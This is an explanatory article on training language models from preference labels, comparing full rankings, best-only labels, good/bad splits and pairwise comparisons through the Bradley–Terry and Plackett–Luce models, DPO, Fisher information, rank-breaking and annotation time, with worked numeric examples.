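# Ranked and unranked groups of responses as feedback for learning from human preferences

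## What ranked and unranked groups of responses are

Learning from human preferences is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The judge may be a person or another model standing in for one. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) attributes part of the method's appeal to how much easier it is to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

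Most work on learning from human preferences uses pairs of responses, with one marked as the winner. But a model can also write five or nine responses to a prompt, and a person who has read them all can do more than name a winner. The responses to one prompt form a group, which is ranked if someone has put them in order from best to worst and unranked otherwise. These two kinds of feedback raise three questions: how much a learner loses without the order, how to train on each kind of label, and how to compare the two fairly.

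### The kinds of label

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and suppose that a model has written these five responses:

- A: Six minutes in boiling water, then a minute in cold water to stop the cooking.
- B: About six minutes.
- C: Somewhere between four and ten minutes, depending on taste.
- D: Twelve minutes.
- E: Eggs are rich in protein.

Five responses make ten pairs. The table shows what a person could record about the group and how many of the ten pairs have a known winner as a result.

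| Label | What the person records | Pairs with a known winner |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst | 10 |
| Top-2 ranking | A best, B second, the rest worse than both | 7 |
| Good/bad split | A and B good; C, D and E bad | 6 |
| Best-only label | A best | 4 |
| One pairwise comparison | A better than C | 1 |
| No label | Nothing | 0 |

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes most of these as an ordered list of the best k items from the set shown. With k = 1, the list is a best-only label, or a pairwise comparison if only two responses are shown. A list that covers the whole set is a full ranking. The good/bad split does not fit this scheme, because A and B are not ranked against each other. To produce the split, a person may have to pick the best two, or may give each response a separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the second case, all five can get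 the same rating, and the group then contains no comparison.

A person who scores each response from 1 to 5 also implicitly ranks the responses, with ties between those that get the same score.

### A missing order, a tie and an incomparable pair

A pair can lack a winner for different reasons. Under the best-only label, C and D have no order because nobody asked the person to rank them, though the person may have a firm view on how they compare. In a tie, the person compared two responses and found them equally good. A person may also compare two responses and be unable to prefer one or call them equal, typically because each is better in a different way.

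An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, shows how a tie differs from an incomparable pair. Someone can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the two were not equal. The same test works on responses. Suppose a labeller cannot choose between response A and a sixth response that gives a vaguer cooking time but warns about salmonella. If the two are tied, fixing a clumsy phrase in A should make the labeller prefer it. If the labeller still cannot choose, the two seem incomparable. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". The objection is a fair one for labelling,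 because a hesitant labeller may have no sharp standard to apply.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let an expert give any of four answers to a comparison: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They attribute incomparability either to a defect in the question or the judge, such as missing data or an ambiguous request, or to a real conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. They argue that answers of the second kind are worth keeping because they show where the conflict lies. Keeping them requires a separate reward number for each objective, because a single number always ranks one response above the other or makes them equal. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, use "incomparable" in another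 sense, for pairs whose order their algorithm cannot predict with enough certainty.

Most training data loses these differences because pairs without a winner are left out. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared responses to legal questions on up to four criteria in turn, let the first difference decide, and discarded ties. This left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. When the supplied documents were not enough to answer the question, the only criterion was whether a response declined to answer, so any two that declined were tied, however different their wording.

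Ties are also more common between closely matched models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent across well-sampled pairs, but 21.1 percent when the two models were close in strength. Dropping ties therefore removes evidence that two models are close and makes small gaps look larger than they are.

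A tie can also enter training as a preference split 50/50, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, distinguish ties where a strict order exists but was not measured finely enough from ties that are genuine results, like a drawn match. For genuine ties, Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend an older model of tied pairs to choices among more than two items. An interface can also rule out ties. Lambert describes an 8-point scale from early RLHF work that has no midpoint, so a labeller who sees no difference must still lean one way.

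### From labels to rewards

A reward model is a model that scores responses, and it learns to do so from preference labels. Engineers usually build one from a language model, by swapping the part that predicts the next word for a small layer that returns a single number, the reward. To fit it they need a rule that links rewards to choices. The standard rule for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

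P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the five egg responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, then A beats B with probability 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88.

The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), with the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller prefers A and 1.31 when the labeller prefers B. Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss over all comparisons is low.

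The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all five rewards leaves every probability unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within groups cannot by themselves show whether the egg responses are better or worse than the responses to another prompt.

For a ranking of more than two responses the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best response from the whole group, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step a response's chance is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over everything still available. For K responses in the order y1, y2, …, yK:

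P(y1, y2, …, yK) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(r(yk)) / (exp(r(yk)) + … + exp(r(yK)))

With the rewards above, the values of exp(r) are 7.389, 2.718, 1, 0.368 and 0.135. The steps are then:

- A from all five: 7.389 / 11.610 = 0.64
- B from the remaining four: 2.718 / 4.221 = 0.64
- C from the remaining three: 1 / 1.503 = 0.67
- D from the last two: 0.368 / 0.503 = 0.73

The product, 0.20, is the probability of the full ranking A, B, C, D, E. If the rewards were equal, each of the 120 possible orders would have a probability of about 0.008. With only two responses, there is a single choice to make, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

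The probabilities of less detailed labels come from the same steps. The best-only label on A uses only the first step and has probability 0.64. The top-2 ranking uses the first two steps and has probability 0.41. In a good/bad split where the person must choose exactly two good responses, A and B could have been chosen in either order, so the probability is the sum over both orders, 0.60.

Turner and colleagues point out that partial rankings need different formulas depending on whether the person ranked all of a subset or only the top n of the full set. If a person saw only A and B and put A first, the probability of that ranking is 0.73. If the person saw all five responses and listed A, then B, as the top two, it is 0.41. If a dataset stores both rankings as "A, B" without recording which responses the person saw, the learner can't tell which formula applies.

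Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available (Luce's axiom). In the example, the odds of choosing A over B are about 2.7 to 1 whether or not C, D and E are there. The assumption is doubtful when a group contains near-copies, as groups from a single model often do, because two almost identical responses may split the votes that one of them would have had alone.

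### Direct preference optimisation

The classic procedure first fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the rewards of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty has a strength, β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution. For any reward r, the language model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty gives response y to prompt x the probability

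π(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where πref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is practically impossible to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model and under the reference model. DPO puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly:

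loss = −log σ(β log(π(yw|x) / πref(yw|x)) − β log(π(yl|x) / πref(yl|x)))

with yw for the preferred response and yl for the rejected one.

At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so every implicit reward is 0, each response in a pair has probability 0.5 of winning, and the loss is 0.69. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that training on "A better than C" has made A twice as likely as before and C half as likely. The implicit rewards are now 0.069 and −0.069, the probability that A wins is 0.53, and the loss is 0.63. For a reward gap of 1, the ratio of A's probability to C's would have to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces from which a model builds text. Raising the probability of each of a hundred tokens in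 A by 10.5 percent is nearly enough.

Z(x) cancels in the Plackett–Luce formula too, so Rafailov and colleagues also give a version of DPO for full rankings, which replaces r with the implicit reward at every step. For five responses, its loss starts at log 120, or 4.79. Neither this version nor the pairwise one allows ties, a gap that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses.

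### Where groups come from

Some groups come from interfaces that show several responses at once. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user several pictures, and the user's choice among them is a best-only label. Other groups come from sampling many responses and scoring them with a reward model. This produces a full order and takes almost no human time, though Tang and Feng note that many academic studies then keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and train on that pair. Some forms of reinforcement learning also sample a group for every prompt.

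The best-known ranked groups were used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model family that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors produced the training data. For the reward model, a labeller saw between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt, scored each one's quality from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, and labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

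OpenAI's researchers converted each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implies, a step known as rank-breaking, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs. A ranking of K responses gives up to K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for 4 responses and 36 for 9. The researchers left out ties, which the interface had encouraged.

Pairs from one ranking overlap, since each response appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. So they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step and averaged the loss over them. This prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each response only once.

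Rank-breaking is also sound in theory, at least in a simplified setting. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that rewards are a linear function of known features. Under those assumptions, the rewards learned from the split pairs approach the correct ones as the data grow, although fitting the whole ranking at once uses the same labels more efficiently.

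## Calculating how much information an ordering adds

The simplest way to compare labels is to count the answers a judge could give. Five responses have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, while a label that names only the best response has five possible values. The base-2 logarithm of each count gives the label's size in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Label on five responses | Possible answers | Bits |
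|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 120 | 6.9 |
| Top-2 ranking | 20 | 4.3 |
| Good/bad split with two good | 10 | 3.3 |
| Best-only label | 5 | 2.3 |
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1.0 |
| No label | 1 | 0 |

By this count, a full ranking contains three times as much information as a best-only label and nearly seven times as much as one comparison. But these figures are upper limits. A judge who sees no difference between D and E still has to rank one above the other, and that arbitrary choice adds a full bit to the count but no information about the judge's preferences.

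Noise can greatly reduce the information in a ranking. Suppose a learner knows that the five egg responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, but not which response has which reward. If the judge's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, a full ranking gives on average 2.5 bits of information about the right arrangement, and the rest of its 6.9 bits is noise. A best-only label gives 0.9 bits, and a comparison of two responses picked at random gives 0.4.

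*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) controls the amount of noise with a temperature, a number that divides every reward before the choice probabilities are calculated. In the limit of zero temperature, the ranking always follows the rewards, and the example above would yield all 6.9 bits. At a very high temperature, every order is almost equally likely, so a ranking of five carries almost no information.

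### The Fisher information in a ranking

Bits measure how well a label identifies the right order. A reward model must also assign numerical rewards, and Fisher information measures how precisely those rewards can be estimated from a given kind of observation. Calculating it means finding the slope of the log-probability of the judge's label with respect to each reward, squaring the slopes, and averaging them over all the labels the judge might have given. A steep slope means that a small change in the reward would make the label much more or less likely, so the label is good evidence about that reward. With many labels, the variance of the estimated rewards is inversely proportional to the information.

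The calculation is easiest when all rewards are equal. In a pairwise comparison, the slope is then 0.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser, so the squared slopes add up to 0.50. This sum is the trace of the Fisher information matrix. It is enough to measure the information here because, with equal rewards, a label on the whole group is equally informative about the gap between any two responses.

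When a judge picks the best of n equal responses, the slope is 1 − 1/n for the chosen response and −1/n for each of the others. The squares of these slopes add up to 1 − 1/n, so a best-only label on K responses has a trace of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.80 for five responses.

Under Plackett–Luce a full ranking is a series of such choices, first from K responses, then from K − 1, and so on down to two. The slopes at different steps are uncorrelated, so their information adds up:

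(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

For five responses, the terms are 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50, which add up to 2.72. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) derived the same quantity in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* for a setting where many people each rank some of a large set of items.

A ranking of five responses carries as much information as about 5.4 independent comparisons (2.72 / 0.50), although it implies ten. The ten are not independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) instead models the feedback on n attempts at a task as n(n − 1)/2 pairwise results, each with its own random outcome. Ten such results would carry 5.0 units of information if each were a fresh judgement, but they could contradict one another, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

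The gap between implied and independent pairs widens as groups grow:

| Responses (K) | Pairs implied by the ranking | Information in the ranking | Worth in independent pairs | Share kept by a best-only label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.92 | 3.8 | 39% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.72 | 5.4 | 29% |
| 9 | 36 | 6.17 | 12.3 | 14% |

Enlarging the group adds little information if the label identifies only the best response. The information rises from 0.50 for a pair towards a limit of 1, so picking the best of a hundred responses provides less than two pairwise comparisons. By the same measure, ranking three responses (1.17) should teach more than picking the best of five (0.80). In simulated driving and lunar-landing tasks, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options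 did as well as picking the best of five. This result roughly fits the calculation, although ranking three showed no advantage.

### Labels with less detail than a ranking

A judge who gives a less detailed label can still have a full order in mind. The probability of the label is then the sum of the probabilities of every full ranking that agrees with it, a rule that Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, apply to partial orders of any shape:

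P(label) = sum of P(σ) over all rankings σ consistent with the label

The rule also covers a label that marks only the worst response. With rewards of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the 24 rankings that end with E have a total probability of 0.70. This case has no single-step formula because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top down.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the sum of the probabilities of all rankings consistent with the label. Its gradient is an average of the gradients for those rankings, each weighted by the ranking's probability given the label. In an unlabelled group, all 120 rankings are consistent. Their probabilities add up to 1 for any rewards, so the loss and its gradient are always zero. A method that learns from unlabelled groups therefore needs a training signal other than this likelihood.

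The sum in this rule can become very long. For example, if a label names only the response in ninth place, the eight responses above it can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways. Khetan and Oh also assume that whoever collects the data fixes the form of the label in advance, such as by asking for exactly two good responses. If judges instead decide how many responses to call good, that number may depend on the quality of the group, and the sum does not account for this.

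The averaging of gradients also gives the Fisher information of every coarser label. With five equal rewards, the slope for a response depends only on its place in the ranking:

| Place | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |

The response in second place, for example, gets −1/5 for not being chosen first and 3/4 for being chosen second. The squares of the five slopes add up to 2.72, as before. If a label does not distinguish two places, both responses get their average slope. If the label separates two good responses from the other three, the good ones get 0.675 each and the others −0.45 each, and the squares add up to 1.52. If the label marks only the worst response, that response keeps its slope of −1.28 and the other four get 0.32 each, and the squares add up to 2.06.

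| Label on five responses | Information | Share of full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 2.72 | 100% |
| Worst response only | 2.06 | 76% |
| Good/bad split with three good | 2.05 | 75% |
| Top-2 ranking | 1.55 | 57% |
| Good/bad split with two good | 1.52 | 56% |
| Best-only label | 0.80 | 29% |
| One pairwise comparison | 0.50 | 18% |
| No label | 0 | 0% |

The order of the top two adds only 0.03 to the information, although it counts for a full bit in the first table. When responses are equally good, first and second place are nearly the same evidence under the model. The position of the split between good and bad responses matters much more. Asking the judge for the two worst responses instead of the two best raises the information from 1.52 to 2.05, with the same number of marks.

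### Why the worst response is more informative than the best

Marking the worst response keeps 76 percent of the information, while marking the best keeps 29 percent. The difference comes from Plackett–Luce's assumption about noise. Hajek and colleagues and Khetan and Oh both explain that the model is equivalent to adding a random amount to each reward and sorting the results. The random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than lower tail. A mediocre response can therefore reach the top through one large random draw, but a good response seldom falls to the bottom. This makes last place stronger evidence of low quality than first place is of high quality.

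Real judges may not behave like this. If a judge picked the worst response first, then the worst of those left, and so on up to the best, the two percentages would swap. With normally distributed noise, which is symmetric, marking the best and marking the worst would each keep 53 percent. The value of a full ranking depends much less on which model of the judge is assumed. A ranking of five is worth about 5.0 comparisons under normal noise, against 5.4 under Plackett–Luce.

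Someone choosing between the two questions should therefore check which end of the ranking judges agree on more, for example by having several people rank the same groups. All these figures also assume that judges are as careful with five responses as with two, but longer lists may well lead to more errors.

### The same calculation with unequal rewards

Equal rewards are a special case, in which the judge is equally likely to choose any response. With rewards of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the five responses have probabilities of 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01 of being the judge's first choice. The information in one choice is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a best-only label this gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, compared with 0.80 for equal rewards, because the outcome is easier to predict.

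The later steps of a full ranking depend on which responses remain, so the calculation averages over every set that could remain. The four steps then contribute 0.53, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.33, for a total of 1.74. A best-only label keeps 31 percent of this total and a top-2 ranking keeps 57 percent. These shares hardly change, even though every label has lost about a third of its information.

The number of pairwise comparisons needed to match a full ranking changes more. A comparison of two responses picked at random now carries 0.24 on average, because many such pairs have an obvious winner, so the full ranking matches about 7.2 of them. A comparison of two responses one point apart carries 0.39, so the ranking matches only 4.4 of those. The advantage of rankings over pairs in any experiment therefore depends partly on how the experimenter chose the pairs.

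### What rank-breaking loses

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with large datasets, rewards learned through rank-breaking have a higher variance than rewards learned by fitting the whole ranking. We can calculate the size of this loss of efficiency when the rewards are equal.

Under rank-breaking, a response's slope is half its wins minus half its losses, so the five places have slopes of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Multiplying these by the Plackett–Luce slopes for the same places and summing the products gives 5.0. The information from rank-breaking is the square of that sum, 25, divided by the sum of the squared rank-breaking slopes, 10. This gives 2.50, or 92 percent of the 2.72 available. For K responses, the information from rank-breaking is 3K(K − 1) / (4(K + 1)). Its share of the available information is 96 percent for three responses and 88 percent for nine, and approaches 75 percent for very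 long rankings.

A loss of this size is hard to detect in practice. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained simulated robots on rankings of three to five images, with five runs per setting. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference between the two ways of using a ranking.

Standard errors are a more serious problem. A program that treats the ten comparisons as independent calculates that the ranking contains 5.0 units of information, twice what rank-breaking extracts, so the standard errors it reports are too small by a factor of about 1.4.

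Weighting the comparisons can recover the lost 8 percent. If each comparison gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of responses still available when its winner was chosen, the rank-breaking slopes become proportional to the Plackett–Luce slopes, at least when rewards are equal. For the ranking A, B, C, D, E, the four comparisons that A wins get a weight of 1/5 each, the three that B wins get 1/4, the two that C wins get 1/3, and the one that D wins gets 1/2.

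When a dataset has groups of different sizes, its rankings also need to be weighted relative to each other. Hajek and colleagues weight each comparison in a ranking of K responses by 1/(K − 1), so the ranking's total weight is proportional to K. The InstructGPT researchers averaged over the pairs from each prompt. This gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking carries about three times as much information.

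With incomplete rankings, rank-breaking can lead to wrong rewards even with unlimited data. Khetan and Oh explain when this happens, building on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues. They call a response a separator if the label places every other response either above or below it, with at least one below. Comparisons between a separator and the responses below it are safe, provided that all the comparisons from one separator get the same weight. Using any other comparison generally leads to this error.

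In a full ranking, every response except the last is a separator, so all ten comparisons are safe. In a top-2 ranking, A and B are separators, so all seven known comparisons are safe. A best-only label on A gives four safe comparisons. A good/bad split with two or more good responses has no separator, so splitting A and B from C, D and E implies six comparisons, none of them safe.

For a smaller example of the error, suppose there are only three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges mark two as good and one as bad. Rank-breaking turns each label into two comparisons, both lost by the bad response. With endless data, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks the responses correctly but puts A above B by 1.52 and B above C by 1.05, when both gaps should be 1. A and B are compared only when one of them is marked bad. A wins 82 percent of those comparisons,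 but would win only 73 percent of direct comparisons with B. Summing the likelihood over the rankings consistent with each label avoids the error.

### How many labels a learner needs

Theorems on sample complexity state how many labels are enough to reach a given accuracy, and how many every method needs at a minimum. They differ in what they count and in what the learner must find.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, consider a learner that has n items and shows a group of k of them in each round. The learner can choose each group in the light of earlier results. Its task is to find a nearly best item, meaning one that would beat the true best with a probability of more than 1/2 − ε, and it must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the judge names only the winner of each group, the number of rounds needed is at least of the order of

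(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

The size of the group does not appear in this formula. A bigger group tests more items at once, but a good item also has more rivals and wins less often, and the two effects cancel. If the judge ranks the top m of each group, the bound falls by a factor of m. Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of both bounds, so a top-m ranking can speed up learning by a factor of up to m. The Fisher calculation also shows this pattern, since a label that names only the best response always gives less than 1 unit of information, and each further place in the ranking adds nearly 1 as long as many responses remain.

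One of their algorithms keeps a current champion and tests it against k − 1 other items at a time. If it learns only the winner of each round, it shows each group (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ) times before deciding whether to replace the champion. For 100 items in groups of five, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 8,300 rounds per group, compared with about 1,700 if it gets full rankings. Nobody collects thousands of labels on the same five responses, so for language models the ratio between these two numbers matters much more than the numbers themselves.

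Hajek and colleagues ask for something harder, an estimate of the reward of every item. In their setting N people each rank K of the n items, following Plackett–Luce, and the rewards lie in a fixed range. For any unbiased method, the worst-case total squared error is at least

(n − 1)² / (N × K) × 1 / (1 − H_K/K)

N × K is the number of items shown, counting repeats. The last factor is 4 for pairs, 1.84 for rankings of five and close to 1 for very long rankings. For the same number of items shown, ranking in fives instead of pairs therefore cuts this minimum error by more than half. In simulations with 1,024 items, Hajek and colleagues found that going from one long ranking to pairs raised the error about fourfold when all rewards were equal and about sixfold when they ranged from −2 to 2.

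They also proved that, if the groups are random, three methods come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error: fitting the whole rankings, rank-breaking into all pairs, and rank-breaking into pairs that share no items. Rank-breaking is nearly optimal in this sense, but its error could still be larger than the best possible by a large constant factor. For example, a group of five yields only two pairs that share no items, and together they carry 1.0 of the available 2.72 units of information.

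The groups must also overlap enough to connect all the items. If no one compares an item from one set with an item from another, the error bound is infinite, because the data don't determine the difference between the two sets' scores. Responses to different prompts normally aren't compared with each other, and a reward model can learn from all of them only because it applies the same parameters to every prompt.

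Zhu and colleagues use shared parameters of this kind, with a linear reward that has one weight for each of d features. Their upper bound on the error from fitting whole rankings grows with K, through a factor of K⁴ under a square root. This doesn't show that longer rankings do harm, because the actual error can be below the bound, and Zhu and colleagues think the K⁴ probably comes from a loose analysis.

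Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same weakness in other work on learning from rankings, where the bounds grow with K² or K³. They proved the first bound of this kind that improves as rankings get longer. Their algorithm receives a prompt in each round and picks the group of responses whose rewards are most uncertain on average, given the labels so far. After T rounds with groups of K, the expected reward of the policy it learns (its rule for choosing a response) falls short of the best possible by an amount of the order of

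d / √(T × K)

Going from pairs to rankings of eight therefore halves the bound on the shortfall. Lee and colleagues also showed that no method can reduce the shortfall below the order of d / (K√T), so longer rankings may help more than their algorithm guarantees.

The result requires that judges follow Plackett–Luce, rewards are linear in the features, T is large, and the learner is free to choose informative groups. The last condition made a difference in simulations with 100 candidate responses per prompt and groups of five. After 200 rounds, the shortfall was 0.04 when the algorithm fitted whole rankings and 0.02 when it used rank-breaking, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 when groups were picked at random. The theorem also counts a ranking of eight as one round, the same as a single comparison, however much longer it takes the judge.

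Rank-breaking did better than the full likelihood in these simulations. This does not contradict the variance result of Zhu and colleagues, because they compare estimates from the same data, while the algorithm of Lee and colleagues also decides which data to collect. When the algorithm fits whole rankings, that decision requires an average over possible rankings, which has to be approximated. Rank-breaking needs only pairwise probabilities, which can be computed exactly. The leading term of the theoretical bound is the same for both versions.

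### Precise rewards and a better policy

Fisher information and the bound of Hajek and colleagues measure how precisely a learner can estimate the rewards. People usually collect labels to train a better policy, but more precise reward estimates do not always lead to one.

To always give the best response, a policy only has to identify it. With the unequal rewards above, a best-only label carries 31 percent of the total information in a full ranking. It keeps 67 percent of the information about the gap between A and B, but only 4 percent about the gap between D and E. The missing information about D and E doesn't matter for a policy that never gives either response. Labels that carry little information on average can therefore be nearly good enough for picking the best response, but training a reward model to detect bad responses requires a different label.

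Choosing between other policies depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Compare a policy that always gives C with one that gives A half the time and E half the time. If C has a reward of 0 and E has −2, the mixed policy is better when A's reward is 3 and worse when it is 1. A judge who never makes mistakes would rank the three responses A, C, E in both cases. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that noiseless comparisons can make it impossible to identify the best policy for this kind of reason. Noise helps because judges reverse the order of two responses more often when their rewards are close, so the frequency of reversals reveals the size of the gap.

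Reward estimates that are accurate on average can still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the learned rewards converge to the true ones under an error measure that gives less weight to responses the data seldom include. A policy that picks the response with the highest learned reward still earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, however many comparisons are used for learning. The reward of a rarely compared response remains uncertain, so its estimate can be too high by chance and lead the policy to pick that response.

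To fix this, they subtract a margin from each estimated reward according to its uncertainty, which makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model works similarly, by keeping the policy close to responses like those in the data. The same failure can occur with full rankings, because ordering a group more finely provides no evidence about responses that rarely appear in the groups.

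## Choosing which labels to collect, and what they cost

Ranking five responses takes an annotator longer than comparing two, but the calculations so far don't account for this difference. Someone with limited annotator hours has to decide how many responses to show, which ones, what to ask about them, how many people to ask, and whether to allow ties.

### Reading time and deciding time

An annotator has to read the prompt and the responses before deciding between them. When the whole group is on one screen, the annotator reads each response once, however detailed the label is. If the same responses are split into separate pairwise tasks, someone has to read each response again for every task it appears in.

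In *Beyond Labels* (2026), crowd workers ranked sets of words by sentiment or picked the highest word in a set. The time to pick a word rose linearly with the size of the set, as one would expect if people check the words one by one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) asked 720 people questions about four items, such as four countries to compare by population. Some people named only the top item and others ranked all four, and they rated the two tasks about equally difficult. However, their answers were hardly better than random guesses, and guessing an order is easy. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), about 1,800 people voted on lists of 10 or 20 city projects. Approving a few projects was the quickest format, followed by choosing projects within a budget and by ranking the whole list.

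There appear to be no published times that compare ranking with choosing the best for long model responses. The nearest measurement is for pairs, from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), in which CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues gave annotators a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, it took 455 seconds, or 9 percent longer. CH-Wang and colleagues think the difference is small because even a plain choice requires careful reading.

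To estimate labeling time, suppose these 419 seconds consist of 119 for the question and document, 120 for each of the two answers and 60 for the decision. Only the total was measured. Suppose also that finding the best of five responses takes four decisions, because each decision eliminates one response, that finding both the best and the worst takes six, and that a full ranking takes seven, the smallest number that is always enough to sort five items. The last column uses the Fisher information for equal rewards.

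| Task | Reading | Decisions | Total time | Information per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 359 s | 1 | 7.0 min | 4.3 |
| Best of five | 719 s | 4 | 16.0 min | 3.0 |
| Best and worst of five | 719 s | 6 | 18.0 min | 7.9 |
| Full ranking of five | 719 s | 7 | 19.0 min | 8.6 |
| All ten pairs, one sitting | 719 s | 10 | 22.0 min | 7.4 to 13.6 |
| All ten pairs, separate tasks | 3,590 s | 10 | 69.8 min | 4.3 |

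Under these assumptions, a full ranking gives more information than a best-only label and takes only three minutes longer. The best-only label is even less efficient than a single pair, since the annotator reads five responses and records little about four of them. The higher figure for ten pairs in one sitting assumes that the annotator judges each pair afresh. Someone who has just read all five responses will probably base all ten answers on the same opinion, which gives the lower figure.

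Ranking saves reading time, so its advantage over pairs shrinks when responses are short. With 5 seconds to read the prompt, 5 to read each response and 10 to make each decision, a ranking provides only 1.4 times as much information per hour as pairs, compared with twice as much in the table. If reading took no time, pairs would provide more information, with 0.50 units per decision compared with 0.39 for a ranking.

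Decisions within a ranking may also be slower. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) had an expert order 50 medical images in two ways, by comparing all 1,225 pairs and by comparing only the pairs that a sorting algorithm selected, a little over 200. The expert took 3.17 seconds per comparison with sorting and 1.23 without it, probably because sorting skips many of the easy pairs. Sorting still cut the total time from 25.1 minutes to 10.6. If the decisions in a ranking of five were slower by the same factor, the ranking in the table would take 30 minutes and provide 5.4 units per hour, which is still more than pairs provide.

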